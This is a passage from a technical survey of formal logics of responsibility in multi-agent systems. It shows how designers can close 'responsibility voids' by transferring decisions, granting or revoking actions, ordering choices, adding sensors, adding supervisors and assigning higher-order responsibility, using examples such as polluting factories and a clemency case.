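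Mohsen and Naumov also consider counting agents that are responsible in either the counterfactual or the seeing-to-it sense. At most one agent sees to a harm in a sequential design, so this broader definition can add one agent on some paths. The level of oversight that a design guarantees still cannot exceed the irrecoverability index.

### Transferring one decision at a time

Control can also pass from one agent to another while a system runs. Van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge's logic, DCL-PC, describes such transfers. Each true-or-false variable belongs to exactly one agent, which can set its value. A basic program has the form "agent *i* gives control of variable *p* to agent *j*". It changes the variable's owner but not its current value. Designers can run these programs in sequence, repeat them, attach conditions or leave a choice between them.

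The formula ◇_A φ means that A can make φ true by setting its own variables while everyone else's stay the same. That is weaker than a guarantee, but the logic can also express guarantees. Let □_B φ mean that φ is true however B sets its variables. In the simultaneous river example, A has a safe action exactly when

◇_A □_B ¬(a ∨ b)

is true. With 20 kg at each factory, it is false, because B may dump. If B gives *b* to A, then ◇_A ¬(a ∨ b) is enough, since A now sets both variables, and this formula is true.

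The same thing happens whenever agents merge. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that a group can bring about a fact exactly when its members can hand their variables to one member, who can then bring it about alone. The result applies to facts about the variables' values, not to facts about who controls them. It is another reason a single controller can prevent any avoidable harm.

Designers can also use DCL-PC to check whether an ability survives repeated transfers. In one example, a server must ensure that two variables are never both true, and two clients want at least one of them to be true. The server always owns one variable, and the other belongs to the client associated with it. A program repeatedly swaps which variable the server owns. Van der Hoek and colleagues express in a formula that, after any number of swaps, the server can still prevent both variables from being true and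 the clients can still make one true. A designer could use the same method to check that a series of transfers always leaves someone able to prevent the harm.

Checking a DCL-PC formula is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time. In *DL-PA and DCL-PC*, Balbiani, Herzig and colleagues (2014) pointed out a mistake in the original proof. Its algorithm reverses the answer of a procedure that searches for one successful choice. The reversed procedure has to consider every choice, so the proof establishes only an exponential bound on time. They gave a new algorithm that splits long repetitions in half and checks each half separately, so the original result still holds.

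### Granting and revoking actions

Some voids can be closed with a smaller change than moving a whole decision. In the clemency example, the state could let the board keep its decision but allow the governor to grant clemency even after the board has refused. This adds an option to the design, which Mohsen and Naumov's repairs cannot do.

*I Would If I Could* introduces a logic for such changes called ATL-D, which extends ATL. It has one operator for granting an action to agents in every state where a condition is true, and another for revoking an action in the same way. If *N* is the formula for "no void" from the section on norms, then

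[refused : grant clemency → {governor}]⁺ *N*

means that there is no void after the governor gains the power to grant clemency where the board has refused. For this to work, the model must include a step between the board's refusal and the execution.

The grant closes the void for the execution of an innocent prisoner. The governor now has the last word on every path, so the governor is responsible for every such execution. The state could go further and let the board grant clemency immediately without the governor. Either body could then save the prisoner, which gives two-oversight. But the table also shows what happens if the harm is clemency for someone who should not have received it:

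| Who can grant clemency | Responsible for a wrongful execution | Responsible for undeserved clemency |
|---|---|---|
| Only both together | The governor if the board supported the petition, otherwise nobody | Both |
| The governor, whatever the board says | The governor | The governor |
| Either one alone | Both | The governor if the governor granted it, nobody if the board did |

The second grant moves the void from one mistake to the other. If the board grants undeserved clemency, it could not have guaranteed a different result, because the governor might have granted clemency anyway. The governor is not responsible either, because the governor had no chance to act. A designer who grants an action to prevent one harm should therefore check what other harms the action makes possible.

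The other operation in ATL-D revokes an action. In the simultaneous river example, revoking A's ability to dump closes the void in the same way as welding A's outlet shut. A change that would leave an agent with no actions in some state has no effect on that agent in that state, as in Galimullin and Kuijer's logic.

Grants and revocations cannot replace each other. Granting an action can make a new outcome reachable, while revoking actions can only narrow what agents may do. The paper proves that each operator can express properties that the other cannot, and that plain ATL can express neither kind of property. But ATL-D can grant only actions whose effects the designer has already described in the model. It cannot reveal, for example, that B could save the fish if someone built a treatment plant.

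Checking an ATL-D formula takes polynomial time, as it does for ATL. The complexity is lower than for DCL-PC partly because the input to ATL-D lists every state, whereas the input to DCL-PC describes states through variables, and *n* variables can represent 2ⁿ states. Deciding whether some change of limited size achieves a goal is NP-complete in ATL-D, even if the designer may only grant actions or only revoke them. Mohsen and Naumov's problem is easier because it has one particular goal and no limit on how many decisions can be reassigned.

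A new action may not help an agent that doesn't know when to use it. *I Would If I Could* therefore introduces ATEL-D, which also represents what agents know. Checking its formulas is harder, at the level of Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time given answers to NP problems along the way. In one example, two robots in a salon have to carry an oxygen tank to a patient called Bob, and the tank moves only if both go the same way. Bob's room is one step to the right, but one robot cannot turn right. In addition, one robot cannot tell the salon from the balcony, and the other cannot tell the salon from Bob's room.

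Letting the second robot turn right everywhere does not solve the problem, because neither robot learns its location. If the designer lets it turn right everywhere except in Bob's room, the second robot can work out that it is in the salon, but the first still cannot. The robots can be sure of reaching Bob in one step only if the designer lets the second robot turn right in the salon alone and tells the first robot about this condition.

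## Can letting agents observe or communicate more close a void?

In the salon example, a new action helped the robots only once they also knew where they were. A designer can also change only what the agents know when they choose, keeping the same actions and which agent can take them. The simplest way is to have the agents choose in order, with each one seeing the earlier choices.

### Choosing in order

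With 20 kg at each of two factories, letting B see A's choice shrinks the void from three harmful profiles to (1,0) and (1,1). This benefit shrinks with more factories. Jiang and Naumov add a third factory with 20 kg that chooses last, and the void then contains six of the seven harmful profiles. Only the last factory can guarantee that the fish survive, and only if the others have held back. With ten such factories, ordering the choices removes one profile from the void and leaves 1,022.

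Ordering works much better when a later agent can still correct an earlier choice. Jiang and Naumov describe a salsa team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume, and the judges disqualify the team unless Ann wears the same colour as at least one of the men. If the three dress without consulting each other, 12 of the 27 combinations lead to disqualification. All 12 are in the void, because nobody can be sure of matching anyone else.

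If they dress in order, the void disappears, but the order determines who is responsible:

| When Ann dresses | Responsible if the team is disqualified |
|---|---|
| First | Bob and Charles |
| Second | Ann and the man who dresses last |
| Last | Ann |

If Ann dresses first, either man can match her, so each can blame the other for not matching her. If she dresses last, she can always match one of the men, and neither man can stop her from choosing a third colour. Four of the six orders replace the void with diffusion of responsibility, and only the two in which Ann dresses last avoid both the void and diffusion.

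In the clemency example, changing who decides first doesn't close the void. The board decides first now, and its refusal leaves the governor powerless to stop the execution. If the governor decided first, a refusal would leave the board equally powerless. Whoever goes first can make the execution inevitable by refusing clemency, but can't prevent it alone.

Jiang and Naumov give road traffic as an example where ordering works. Give-way signs, the time of arrival at a junction and the "priority to the right" rule determine which driver decides first, and so which driver is responsible for a collision. But these rules are also laws, and a driver who ignores a give-way sign is legally responsible, so the repair depends on law as well as ordering.

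### Power without knowledge

Having agents act in order helps only if the later agents learn what the earlier ones did. Naumov and Tao represent what each agent knows by specifying which decision points it cannot tell apart. An agent must have the same actions at any two points it cannot tell apart, since otherwise it could distinguish them by its options.

In the tied election, Alice is the candidate who holds the straws and Bob is the one who pulls. Bob cannot tell whether the long straw is on the left or the right. He has a winning action in each case, but no single action wins in both.

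The formal test for epistemic responsibility takes this into account. Let K(a, o) be the set of points from which agent *a* knows how to guarantee outcome *o*. We find it by marking points, starting from the leaves:

1. We mark every leaf with outcome *o*.
2. We mark a point if *a* has a single action that leads to a marked point whatever the others do, both there and at every point that *a* cannot tell apart from it.
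3. We also mark a point if all of *a*'s actions there lead to marked points.

Agent *a* is epistemically responsible for a harm if the path to it ran through a point in K(a, no harm). For Bob, we mark only the leaves where he wins, so he is not responsible for losing.

The third rule covers agents that forget. If an agent loses track of where it is, but every action it can take leads to a point where it will know what to do, it can safely take any of them. Naumov and Tao include this case because some real procedures ask people to forget, as when a judge tells a jury to ignore a witness. They agree that the first two rules seem to be enough for agents that remember everything.

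The earlier *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) uses a weaker condition. The agent must have a *uniform* strategy, which prescribes the same action at points the agent cannot tell apart, but the strategy only has to succeed from the agent's actual point. "Pull the right-hand straw" is a uniform strategy, and it wins if the long straw happens to be on the right, so Bob would still be responsible for losing. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) requires the strategy to succeed from every point the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one, so Bob is not responsible.

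The difference can determine whether a design has a void. In an example from Yazdanpanah and colleagues, four community leaders visit a king. N and E carry pills with 1 g and 3 g of poison, and W and S carry pills with 3 g and 5 g of an antidote. One gram of either substance neutralises one gram of the other, and a leftover 4 g of either is lethal. N and E first decide whether to drop their pills into the king's wine. W and S then decide independently whether to add theirs, without knowing what is in the cup.

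In a variation, N keeps its pill and the other three drop theirs. The wine ends up with 5 g of surplus antidote, and the king dies. W could have saved him by keeping its pill, because the wine would then have contained a surplus of 3 g of poison or 2 g of antidote, depending on whether S dropped its pill. W is therefore responsible under Yazdanpanah and colleagues' condition. But W did not know that E had added poison. If the cup had held only wine, S's pill alone would have killed the king, and W, which had only antidote, could not have countered it. Under Baier and colleagues' condition, W is not responsible, and neither is S, which could not rule out that the cup already held 4 g of poison.

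A designer using the weaker condition would find two responsible agents here and see no reason to change anything. Under the stricter condition, the designer would find a void and could close it for this outcome by letting W or S see what is in the cup. The stricter condition seems right for repair, since an agent can't use a guarantee it doesn't know it has.

The stricter condition is not necessarily harder to check. Baier and colleagues prove that checking it on a game tree takes polynomial time when agents have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they saw or did. The marking procedure above also takes polynomial time. Yazdanpanah and colleagues' problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, partly because their agents choose actions based only on their current state and must choose the same action in states they cannot tell apart.

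### Dictators who do not know their power

When agents see all the earlier moves, a design has a responsible agent for both outcomes exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. Naumov and Tao show that hidden moves complicate this. They distinguish two kinds of dictator:

- An *epistemic dictator* knows how to guarantee either outcome.
- A *semi-epistemic dictator* knows how to guarantee one outcome, and also has a strategy that would guarantee the other but may not know which one it is.

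If every path contains an epistemic dictator, every outcome has an epistemically responsible agent. If every outcome has such an agent, every path contains a semi-epistemic dictator. Neither converse is true, so the void-free designs include all epistemic elected dictatorships and some, but not all, of the other semi-epistemic ones.

Naumov and Tao show that semi-epistemic dictators are not enough to prevent a void by giving Bob the option to withdraw instead of pulling a straw. Bob now knows he can lose the seat by withdrawing, and one of the two straws would win it, so he is a semi-epistemic dictator wherever Alice puts the long straw. But if he pulls the short straw, he loses, and the outcome is in the void because nobody knew how to get him elected.

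Another example, not from the paper, shows that a design can be void-free without an epistemic dictator on every path. A secretary sends an application to B or C. C may approve it, reject it or forward it to B. A forwarded application ends in rejection whatever B does, but B can't at first tell it from a direct one. If the application is direct, B can approve it at once, ask C to decide, or wait a day. After waiting, B learns that the application is direct and can approve or reject it.

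Suppose B approves a direct application at once. B is responsible because it knew how to ensure a rejection, by taking another day and rejecting the application if it turned out to be direct. But B did not know how to ensure an approval, since the application might have been forwarded, so B was only a semi-epistemic dictator. On every other path, B or C at some point knows how to bring about either decision, so every outcome has a responsible agent.

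A semi-epistemic dictator is also an ordinary dictator, because it has a strategy for each outcome. So if someone must be responsible for both outcomes, a designer cannot avoid having a dictator by hiding moves.

### A sensor as a finer division

For each agent, the tree divides into groups of points that look the same to that agent. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (2018) represents an observation as this kind of division and requires strategies to prescribe the same action after histories that look the same. A sensor or a truthful message splits some groups into smaller ones.

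The split can be very coarse and still close a void. Take the three factories that must each dump on one of three days, and suppose that A and B choose first but C sees neither choice. C can't be sure of avoiding a day that the other two share, so nobody is responsible if all three dump on the same day. A and B can choose in nine ways, but C only needs a light that comes on when both have picked day 1. If the light is on, C can safely use day 2. If it is off, C can safely use day 1, because at most one other factory will dump then. C is now responsible for every harm, though it has learned very little about its competitors' plans.

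Baier and colleagues prove more generally that, in a game with perfect recall, a single agent is responsible for every possible harm if and only if it had a strategy at the start that would have prevented them all. C's strategy is to use day 2 if the light is on and day 1 otherwise. A designer who wants one agent to be responsible for every harm therefore only needs to check whether an agent has such a strategy at the start.

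Two facts about sensors follow from Naumov and Tao's definition:

- **Extra observation never removes responsibility.** The second marking rule requires one action that works at every point in a group. If a sensor splits the group, an action that worked at all its points still works in each part. Every point that we marked before therefore stays marked. What the other agents see makes no difference, because the rule already allows them to do anything.
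- **Extra observation cannot close a void that remains under perfect information.** If an agent can tell all the points apart, each group contains one point, and the marking procedure becomes ordinary backward induction. By the first fact, a weaker sensor can't mark any point that this procedure leaves unmarked.

Extra observation can only add responsible agents, so it can close voids but also create diffusion. Suppose Ann dresses first and the dancers wear coats until the opening ceremony. If only Bob looks under Ann's coat, he alone is responsible for a disqualification, but if Charles looks too, both are responsible. When Ann has to dress first, restricting who sees her costume avoids this diffusion.

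### Reports, unread gauges and errors

Both facts assume that the sensor changes only what an agent can tell apart. A report from another agent may not meet this condition. Suppose A tells B whether it has dumped, but can lie. If B hears "I held back", A may still have dumped, so B has no guarantee and all three profiles remain in the void. A ban on false reports helps if B may rely on others to obey the law, as in Shi and Naumov's work. B is then responsible if it dumps after a truthful report that A held back, and A is legally responsible if it lied and the fish die. If A dumps and admits it, no one is responsible, just as with a sensor. A promise is weaker than a report, because A can still break it.

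An agent may also choose not to look. Suppose a gauge shows what A has done, but B has to walk over and read it. A holds back, and B dumps without reading the gauge. B is not epistemically responsible, because B did not know that the fish could still be saved, though most people would blame B anyway. Under the same test, Bob would be responsible for losing if he could have peeked at the straws and didn't, because peeking was certain to show him how to win, whereas the gauge might only have shown B that the fish were already doomed. A designer can avoid this problem by displaying the reading automatically or by legally requiring B to read it, so that B breaks the law by not looking.

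Errors have a similar effect. If the gauge is wrong one time in a hundred, A may still have dumped when it shows that A held back. B again has no guarantee, so under the strict test the gauge makes no difference. That test seems too harsh for real sensors, since none are perfect. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) offers a logic that combines probability with knowledge, time and strategic power, and that a program can check efficiently. A designer could perhaps use such a logic to require that somebody knew how to keep the risk below 1%.

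### A test to run before adding a channel

Together, the two facts mean that the void after any observation repair lies between the present void and the void under perfect information. A designer can find both limits before buying any sensors:

1. Find the present void with the marking procedure for epistemic responsibility.
2. Find the void that would remain if every agent saw all the earlier moves, using ordinary backward induction.
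3. If the two are the same, choose a different kind of repair.
4. Otherwise, take each outcome that is only in the first void and look along its path for an agent that could have guaranteed prevention but did not know how. The points it confused with the actual one show what it needs to learn.
5. After choosing a sensor, repeat the first step and check for diffusion.

In an example from Baier and colleagues, ten marksmen form a firing squad, knowing that exactly one rifle has a live bullet but not whose. If the prisoner dies, no marksman is individually responsible, because none knew that holding fire would save the prisoner. With perfect information, the marksman with the live bullet would be responsible. Closing the void would require telling every marksman whether his rifle has the live bullet, because anyone not told might be the one who has it. But the uncertainty is probably there to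 spare the marksmen this knowledge. Secret ballots also hide votes for a reason, and a designer should find out why information is hidden before revealing it.

In the second example, a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires another gun that is already loaded. Guard 2 doesn't know whether guard 1 has loaded the gun, while guard 3 knows everything that has happened. Suppose guard 1 loads and guard 2 fires. Nobody is responsible, and the test shows that adding an indicator to tell guard 2 when the gun is loaded would not close the void. Even if guard 2 knew, it could not guarantee the prisoner's survival by holding fire, because guard 3 might shoot. Taking away guard 3's gun would close the void.

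| System | Present void | Void with perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| Straws, where the harm is that Bob loses | Both ways of losing | None |
| Firing squad | Every death | None |
| Three guards | Guard 1 loads and guard 2 fires | The same |
| Clemency, with the board first | The board declines | The same |
| Two factories, A acts earlier and B doesn't see it | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | (1,0), (1,1) |
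| Two factories act at the same moment | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | The same |

The last two rows have the same present void, and in both B doesn't know A's choice. If A has already acted, a sensor can show B the result, but if they act at the same moment, there is nothing to see yet, so the designer must first make B wait. The model should therefore represent an unseen earlier choice as a separate point in the tree, and a simultaneous one as a choice by both agents at the same point. Designers who draw simultaneous choices as a sequence, which is common in game theory, will overestimate what a sensor can do.

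Making agents wait creates problems that adding a sensor doesn't. Ten agents that take turns need ten rounds of decisions instead of one, and the designer has to decide what happens if the first agent never acts. The designer also chooses the order, which in the salsa example determines whether the repair creates diffusion. When the agents already act at different times, the order is usually fixed, and the designer can only choose who sees what.

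### How few sensors are enough?

Suppose the designer has a list of possible sensors, each of which lets one agent tell certain points apart. If all of them together close the void, the designer can easily find a minimal selection by checking the sensors one at a time and removing each one unless the void would return without it. This works because adding a sensor never reopens a void, although adding a ban can.

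Finding the smallest selection of sensors that closes a void is hard. The argument here is new. Suppose A hides a key in one of *n* boxes, B may open only one, and the harm is that B doesn't find the key. Each sensor shows B whether the key is in a certain group of boxes. B is epistemically responsible for every failure only if the chosen sensors always identify the right box. Choosing the fewest sensors that do this is the *minimum test collection* problem, which is known to be NP-hard. A program can check any selection in polynomial time, so deciding whether a given number of sensors is enough to close a void is NP-complete when the input lists the whole tree.

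In the box example, the designer can repeatedly add the sensor that separates the most pairs of boxes that B still confuses. This simple method uses at most roughly 2 ln *n* times as many sensors as necessary. The choice of sensors can matter a lot. With eight boxes, three sensors are enough if each one splits the boxes in half in a different way, but B needs seven if each sensor covers only one box.

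Engineers have studied similar problems for much longer. In a *discrete-event system*, events such as "valve opens" change the state, and a supervisor sees some events and can block some. *Minimization of Sensor Activation in Discrete-Event Systems with Control Delays* (2023) cites work by Lafortune as showing that selecting the sensors for such a supervisor is NP-complete. *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (2010) builds on work by Cassez, Tripakis and Altisen on which sensors are needed to detect faults, including *dynamic* observers, which can switch sensors on and off. Switching would suit the light in the three-day example, since C needs it only just before choosing. But these problems concern blocking forbidden events or detecting faults, and nobody seems to have shown that their algorithms also find the fewest sensors that close a responsibility void.

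Another line of work uses partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which model an agent that cannot see the full state and whose actions have uncertain outcomes. *Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu, 2017) studies how to find the weakest additional sensors that let an agent with little memory reach a goal with probability 1. The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete. In three standard examples, its method needs far fewer sensors than earlier solutions, without a more complicated policy.

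Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, instead ask which observations keep an agent's expected cost below a limit. In one example, an agent starts at a random cell of a 3 by 3 grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. If it always knows where it is, it needs 2.25 steps on average. Two sensors in the two cells above the goal give the same average, because the agent can go down when it detects a sensor and right when it doesn't. If the designer moves the lower sensor to the middle of the top row, the average rises to 2.75.

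Another of their examples shows that the number of observations can matter less than what they distinguish. An agent starts at one of four places on a line, two on each side of the goal, and each attempted move succeeds half the time. The designer can use two labels for the four places. If the labels show which side of the goal the agent is on, it can walk straight there. If they show only the distance, the agent doesn't know which way to go, and it needs 10 steps on average if it picks a direction at random each time. Remembering what it has tried cuts the average to about 4.7, so memory can partly make up for poor sensors.

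Konsta and colleagues prove that their problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve every case. It becomes NP-complete if the agent must always respond to the same observation with the same action. If the agent may also choose at random, but still can't remember past observations, the problem can be solved using computer memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. In *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains*, Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues (2026) solve the original test cases about 1,000 times faster and handle systems about 75 times larger. A method that breaks the problem into parts then gives further improvements of about 1,000 times in speed and 100 times in system size.

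The undecidability result does not carry over to voids in finite trees. Such a tree has only finitely many possible divisions, so a program can at least try them all. For systems that may run forever, the difficulty of choosing observations that close a void is an open question. The positive results don't carry over automatically either, because reaching a goal with probability 1 is weaker than guaranteeing it. Even if every move on the line succeeded, an agent that flipped coins would reach the goal with probability 1 but might miss any given deadline. An agent that can prevent a harm with probability 1 or on average, but can't guarantee prevention, is not responsible under the tests used here. Zvizdenco and colleagues' solvers might still help if somebody replaced their cost limit with a requirement of guaranteed prevention, but the team has not tested this.

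Work on decentralised control comes closest to repairing a void with messages. Several controllers each see and block different events, and the designer wants them to communicate as little as possible. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) cites work from 2016 that treats minimal sensor activation and minimal communication together. A central condition, *co-observability*, requires that whenever an event would break the rules, some controller that can block it has seen enough to know it should do so. Deciding whether a system meets this condition is PSPACE-complete, according to work cited in *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015).

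A co-observable system can still have a void, as the river example shows. With 20 kg at each factory, each can block its own dumping and knows that dumping would kill the fish. The factories therefore meet the condition without exchanging any messages, and together they can save the fish. But neither can do so alone when they act at the same time, so the void remains. Messages that let a team of controllers succeed may therefore leave nobody individually responsible when the team fails.

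If messages must be truthful and come from a fixed list, finding the fewest that close a void is NP-hard by the argument about boxes, since A could send B the same information that the sensors provide. In a real exchange, agents may choose each message based on what they have heard so far, which could greatly reduce the number they need. No one appears to have worked out how few messages such an exchange needs to close a void.

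## Can adding a supervisor close a void?

Suppose both factories, each with 20 kg of pollutant, discharge into one pipe that leads to the river, and the designer puts a supervisor at the end of it. After the factories have chosen, the supervisor can close the pipe and block all the pollutant. The fish now die only if at least one factory dumps and the supervisor leaves the pipe open. The supervisor could have closed the pipe in every such case, so the supervisor is responsible for every death and the void disappears. If the factories choose simultaneously, neither is responsible, because the other might have dumped and the supervisor might have left the pipe open.

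A *veto supervisor* can block the harm. An *assigning supervisor* cannot, but it can make sure that somebody else is responsible if the harm occurs.

### A veto over the harm

The veto supervisor in this example knows how to save the fish even if it can't see either factory, because closing the pipe works whatever the factories have done. It also doesn't have to act last, since it could close the pipe before the factories choose.

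Unlike the dean, who can guarantee either result, the supervisor can guarantee only that the fish live. It can't kill them if both factories hold back.

A veto also leaves other agents' responsibility intact. Anyone who could prevent the harm before can still do so, because the supervisor can only remove harms. For example, if B sees A's choice, B is still responsible for dumping after A has held back, and the supervisor is now responsible too. Mohsen and Naumov do not discuss supervisors, but it follows from their construction that a veto over every harmful ending raises their irrecoverability index by one, since the harm now takes one more mistake. A designer who already has one responsible agent for every harm can therefore get two by adding a veto.

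### When needless blocking is a harm too

The supervisor can avoid all responsibility for dead fish by never opening the pipe. Suppose the factories also release clean water through it, and a farm downstream needs that water. We now count it as harm to leave the pipe open when a factory has dumped or to close it when neither has. For each of the four combinations of factory choices, the supervisor has one right action and one wrong one.

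If the supervisor can't see what the factories have done, neither action is right in every case, so it doesn't know how to prevent the harm. The factories can't prevent it either, because the supervisor may choose wrongly whatever they do. All four harmful outcomes are in the void, including one that occurs when both factories have behaved perfectly, so adding a blind supervisor makes the design worse.

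The void shrinks as the supervisor sees more:

| What the supervisor can see | Outcomes in the void |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Pipe open after (1,0), (0,1) or (1,1); pipe closed after (0,0) |
| Whether A has dumped | Pipe open after (0,1); pipe closed after (0,0) |
| Whether the pipe contains pollutant | None |

A single sensor in the pipe is enough, and it doesn't have to show which factory dumped. If each factory had only 10 kg, the sensor would have to show whether the load had reached 15 kg. In general, a supervisor that acts once, at the end, must be able to distinguish every case where blocking is necessary from every case where it isn't. If it can't tell a case of one kind from a case of the other, whichever action it takes may be wrong. The supervisor also now has to wait until the factories have acted, because there is nothing to detect before then.

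A designer can miss this problem by checking the two harms separately. The blind supervisor could have saved the fish by closing the pipe, and it could have avoided a needless closure by leaving the pipe open. It is therefore responsible for each harm when that harm is considered alone, even though it could not be sure of avoiding both. Applying the wider wording gives a fairer result for the supervisor, just as it gave a stricter one for the factories around the three lakes.

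With the sensor, the supervisor becomes a dictator. It can guarantee that no harm occurs, or guarantee harm by always choosing the wrong action. If B sees that A has held back and dumps anyway, B is responsible for the dead fish but not for the wider harm, because the supervisor might have closed the pipe needlessly if B had held back. Running the check with both wordings of the harm is worthwhile because the wider one alone would miss B's responsibility for the fish. The design also requires one agent to have time to inspect every discharge, which may be too much to ask of a human reviewer.

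### Responsibility for the void itself

A supervisor who assigns tasks is useful when nobody can block the harm alone. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov give the example of a paper that a conference has failed to review. If the chair of the programme committee assigned the paper to a member, that member is responsible for the missing review. If the chair assigned it to nobody, no one is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for the fact that no one is. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility.

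The definition of second-order responsibility applies the counterfactual test to the void instead of the harm. An agent is second-order responsible if the outcome is in the void and the agent at some point had a strategy that would have kept it out. Outcomes in the void for which nobody is second-order responsible form the second-order void. For example, if the chair falls ill and nobody has appointed a replacement, the missing review belongs to the second-order void. Third and higher orders apply the same test to the void of the order below.

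When A chooses before B and each has 20 kg, the void consists of (1,0) and (1,1), the two profiles in which A dumps. A could have avoided both by not dumping. If B had then dumped, B would have been responsible. A is therefore second-order responsible for the death of the fish under both profiles, and the second-order void is empty.

This does not work if the factories choose simultaneously, a case Jiang and Naumov leave aside when they turn to higher orders. If A holds back, B may still dump, and (0,1) is also in the void. Neither factory can keep the outcome out of the void, so the same three profiles remain there at every order.

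Adding an assigning supervisor solves this. Suppose a regulator decides, before the factories choose, whether to weld A's outlet shut. The regulator can't guarantee that the fish survive, because B may dump anyway. But welding the outlet shut makes B responsible for any deaths, as with regimentation. If the regulator leaves the outlet open and the fish die, nobody is responsible for the deaths, but the regulator is second-order responsible.

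*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2024) introduced this hierarchy of voids and applied it to a real case. Barry Beach, sentenced to 100 years in prison for murder, asked Montana for clemency in 2014. The state board had made clear it would refuse, but the governor supported him. Legislators then introduced a bill that would let the governor grant clemency whatever the board decided.

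In Shi's model, the legislature first accepts or rejects the bill. If it rejects the bill and the board refuses clemency, nobody is responsible for Beach staying in prison. The legislature is second-order responsible, because accepting the bill would have left the decision to the governor, who would then have been responsible for a refusal. The board is also second-order responsible, because it could have passed the decision to the governor by supporting the petition. In reality, the Montana House approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor freed Beach that November. The bill gave the governor the same power that closed the void in the clemency example, and Shi also identifies who could grant that power.

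Under Shi's definition, which is stricter than the one used so far, seeing-to-it responsibility would not have closed this void. The agent must have been able to guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last alternative. The board meets these conditions by refusing when the model includes only the board and the governor, but not when the legislature moves first, because the legislature could have taken away the board's veto. Shi proves that if passing either this test or the counterfactual one is enough for responsibility, a design with two agents never has a void when the harm was avoidable; a design with three agents can.

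### Why the orders run out

Return to the three factories with 20 kg each that choose in the order A, B, C. Six of their seven harmful profiles are in the void, but somebody is responsible for each of them at a higher order:

| Profiles (A, B, C) | Responsible | Order |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,1) | C | First |
| (0,1,0), (0,1,1) | B | Second |
| (1,0,0), (1,0,1), (1,1,0), (1,1,1) | A | Third |

After A has held back, B can also hold back to ensure that C is responsible for any deaths. If B dumps instead, B is second-order responsible. A cannot guarantee that someone will be first-order responsible, because B may dump, but by holding back it can guarantee that someone will be responsible at the first or second order. In each row, the responsible agent is the first factory to dump, which is probably the one most people would have named.

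Group responsibility gives a less definite answer. Under (0,1,1), B and C could have saved the fish together, so the smallest responsible group contains both, and Jiang and Naumov point out that B and C can blame each other. Second-order responsibility singles out B here, but it doesn't always single out one agent. In Beach's case, the board and the legislature are both second-order responsible, so diffusion can return at a higher order.

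Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents act once each in sequence, and each sees the earlier choices, the *n*-th order void is always empty, provided that some combination of actions avoids the harm. To see why, pick such a combination and call it the plan:

- Suppose everyone before the last agent has followed the plan. The last agent can avoid the harm by following it too, so if the harm occurs, the last agent is first-order responsible.
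- Suppose everyone before the last two agents has followed the plan. If the next-to-last agent follows it as well, any harm will have a first-order responsible agent. So if the outcome ends up in the void, the next-to-last agent is second-order responsible.
- Each step back towards the first agent adds at most one order. Nobody acts before the first agent, so the argument covers every possible outcome by order *n*.

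The void can disappear sooner. If A has 20 kg and B and C have 10 kg each, the only profiles in the void are those in which A dumps, and A is second-order responsible for all of them.

Shi had already proved a bound for trees in which an agent may act several times. If a tree has N endings and the harm is avoidable, the void of order N − 1 is empty. As long as a void is not empty, the tree has a point where some agent can rule out every ending in the void, but where such an ending is still possible. That agent is responsible for at least one of those endings, so each higher order removes at least one ending from the void. For ten factories that choose in sequence, this bound gives order 1,023, while Jiang and Naumov's gives order 10. Checking whether a particular order is high enough gets rapidly harder as the order rises.

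### A repair or a new label?

Calling A second-order responsible doesn't make the fish safer, because A and B each have the same two actions as before. One could therefore object that higher-order responsibility only relabels the void. The theorem strengthens this objection, because every sequential design with an avoidable harm must pass the test, so passing it doesn't distinguish good designs from bad ones. For example, ten factories with 20 kg each have 1,022 profiles in the void, yet their tenth-order void is empty.

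A void's order shows where the design went wrong. Shi suggests that a first-order void often means that managers have not assigned tasks in an accountable way, and a second-order void often means that the leadership has not defined the managers' roles well enough for them to do so. For example, if nobody was assigned to a conference paper, the conference needs to talk to its chair, but if the chair was ill and had no deputy, it needs a rule about deputies.

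This reply is convincing for an agent whose job is to assign tasks. The conference can require the chair to assign every paper by a set date. If the chair does so, some member is responsible for each missing review; otherwise the chair is legally responsible. The reply is weaker for factory A, which had no such job and just dumped its pollutant. Still, the higher-order test gives the common-sense result that A killed the fish, while the plain counterfactual test does not.

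Giving a regulator or a chair the power to assign responsibility counts as a repair because it changes the system, whereas working out who is fourth-order responsible in an existing system only diagnoses it. A designer who aims for higher-order responsibility should probably stop at the second order and check that whoever is responsible at that order has the authority and time to assign the work.

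Shi also suggests using higher-order responsibility when it is not appropriate to blame the directly responsible agent. A guardian could then be held responsible for a young child's responsibility, or a designer for an autonomous agent's. However, meeting the formal test may not justify blame. Suppose the board supports Beach's petition and the governor refuses it. The governor is responsible for Beach staying in prison, and the board is responsible for the governor's responsibility, because the board could have prevented it by refusing the petition itself. But Beach would have stayed in prison anyway, so this is hardly a reason to blame the board.

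### Roles and the links between them

To compute higher-order responsibility, a designer needs a full model of the game. Work on organisational structure starts from something simpler, a chart of roles and the relations between them. Grossi, Dignum and colleagues (2005), in *Foundations of Organizational Structures in Multiagent Systems*, distinguish three relations:

- **Power:** an agent in role *r* can delegate a goal to an agent in role *s*, who is then obliged to achieve it.
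- **Coordination:** an agent in role *r* can inform an agent in role *s*, who then knows what it has been told.
- **Control:** an agent in role *r* monitors an agent in role *s*, and if the latter fails, must achieve the goal itself.

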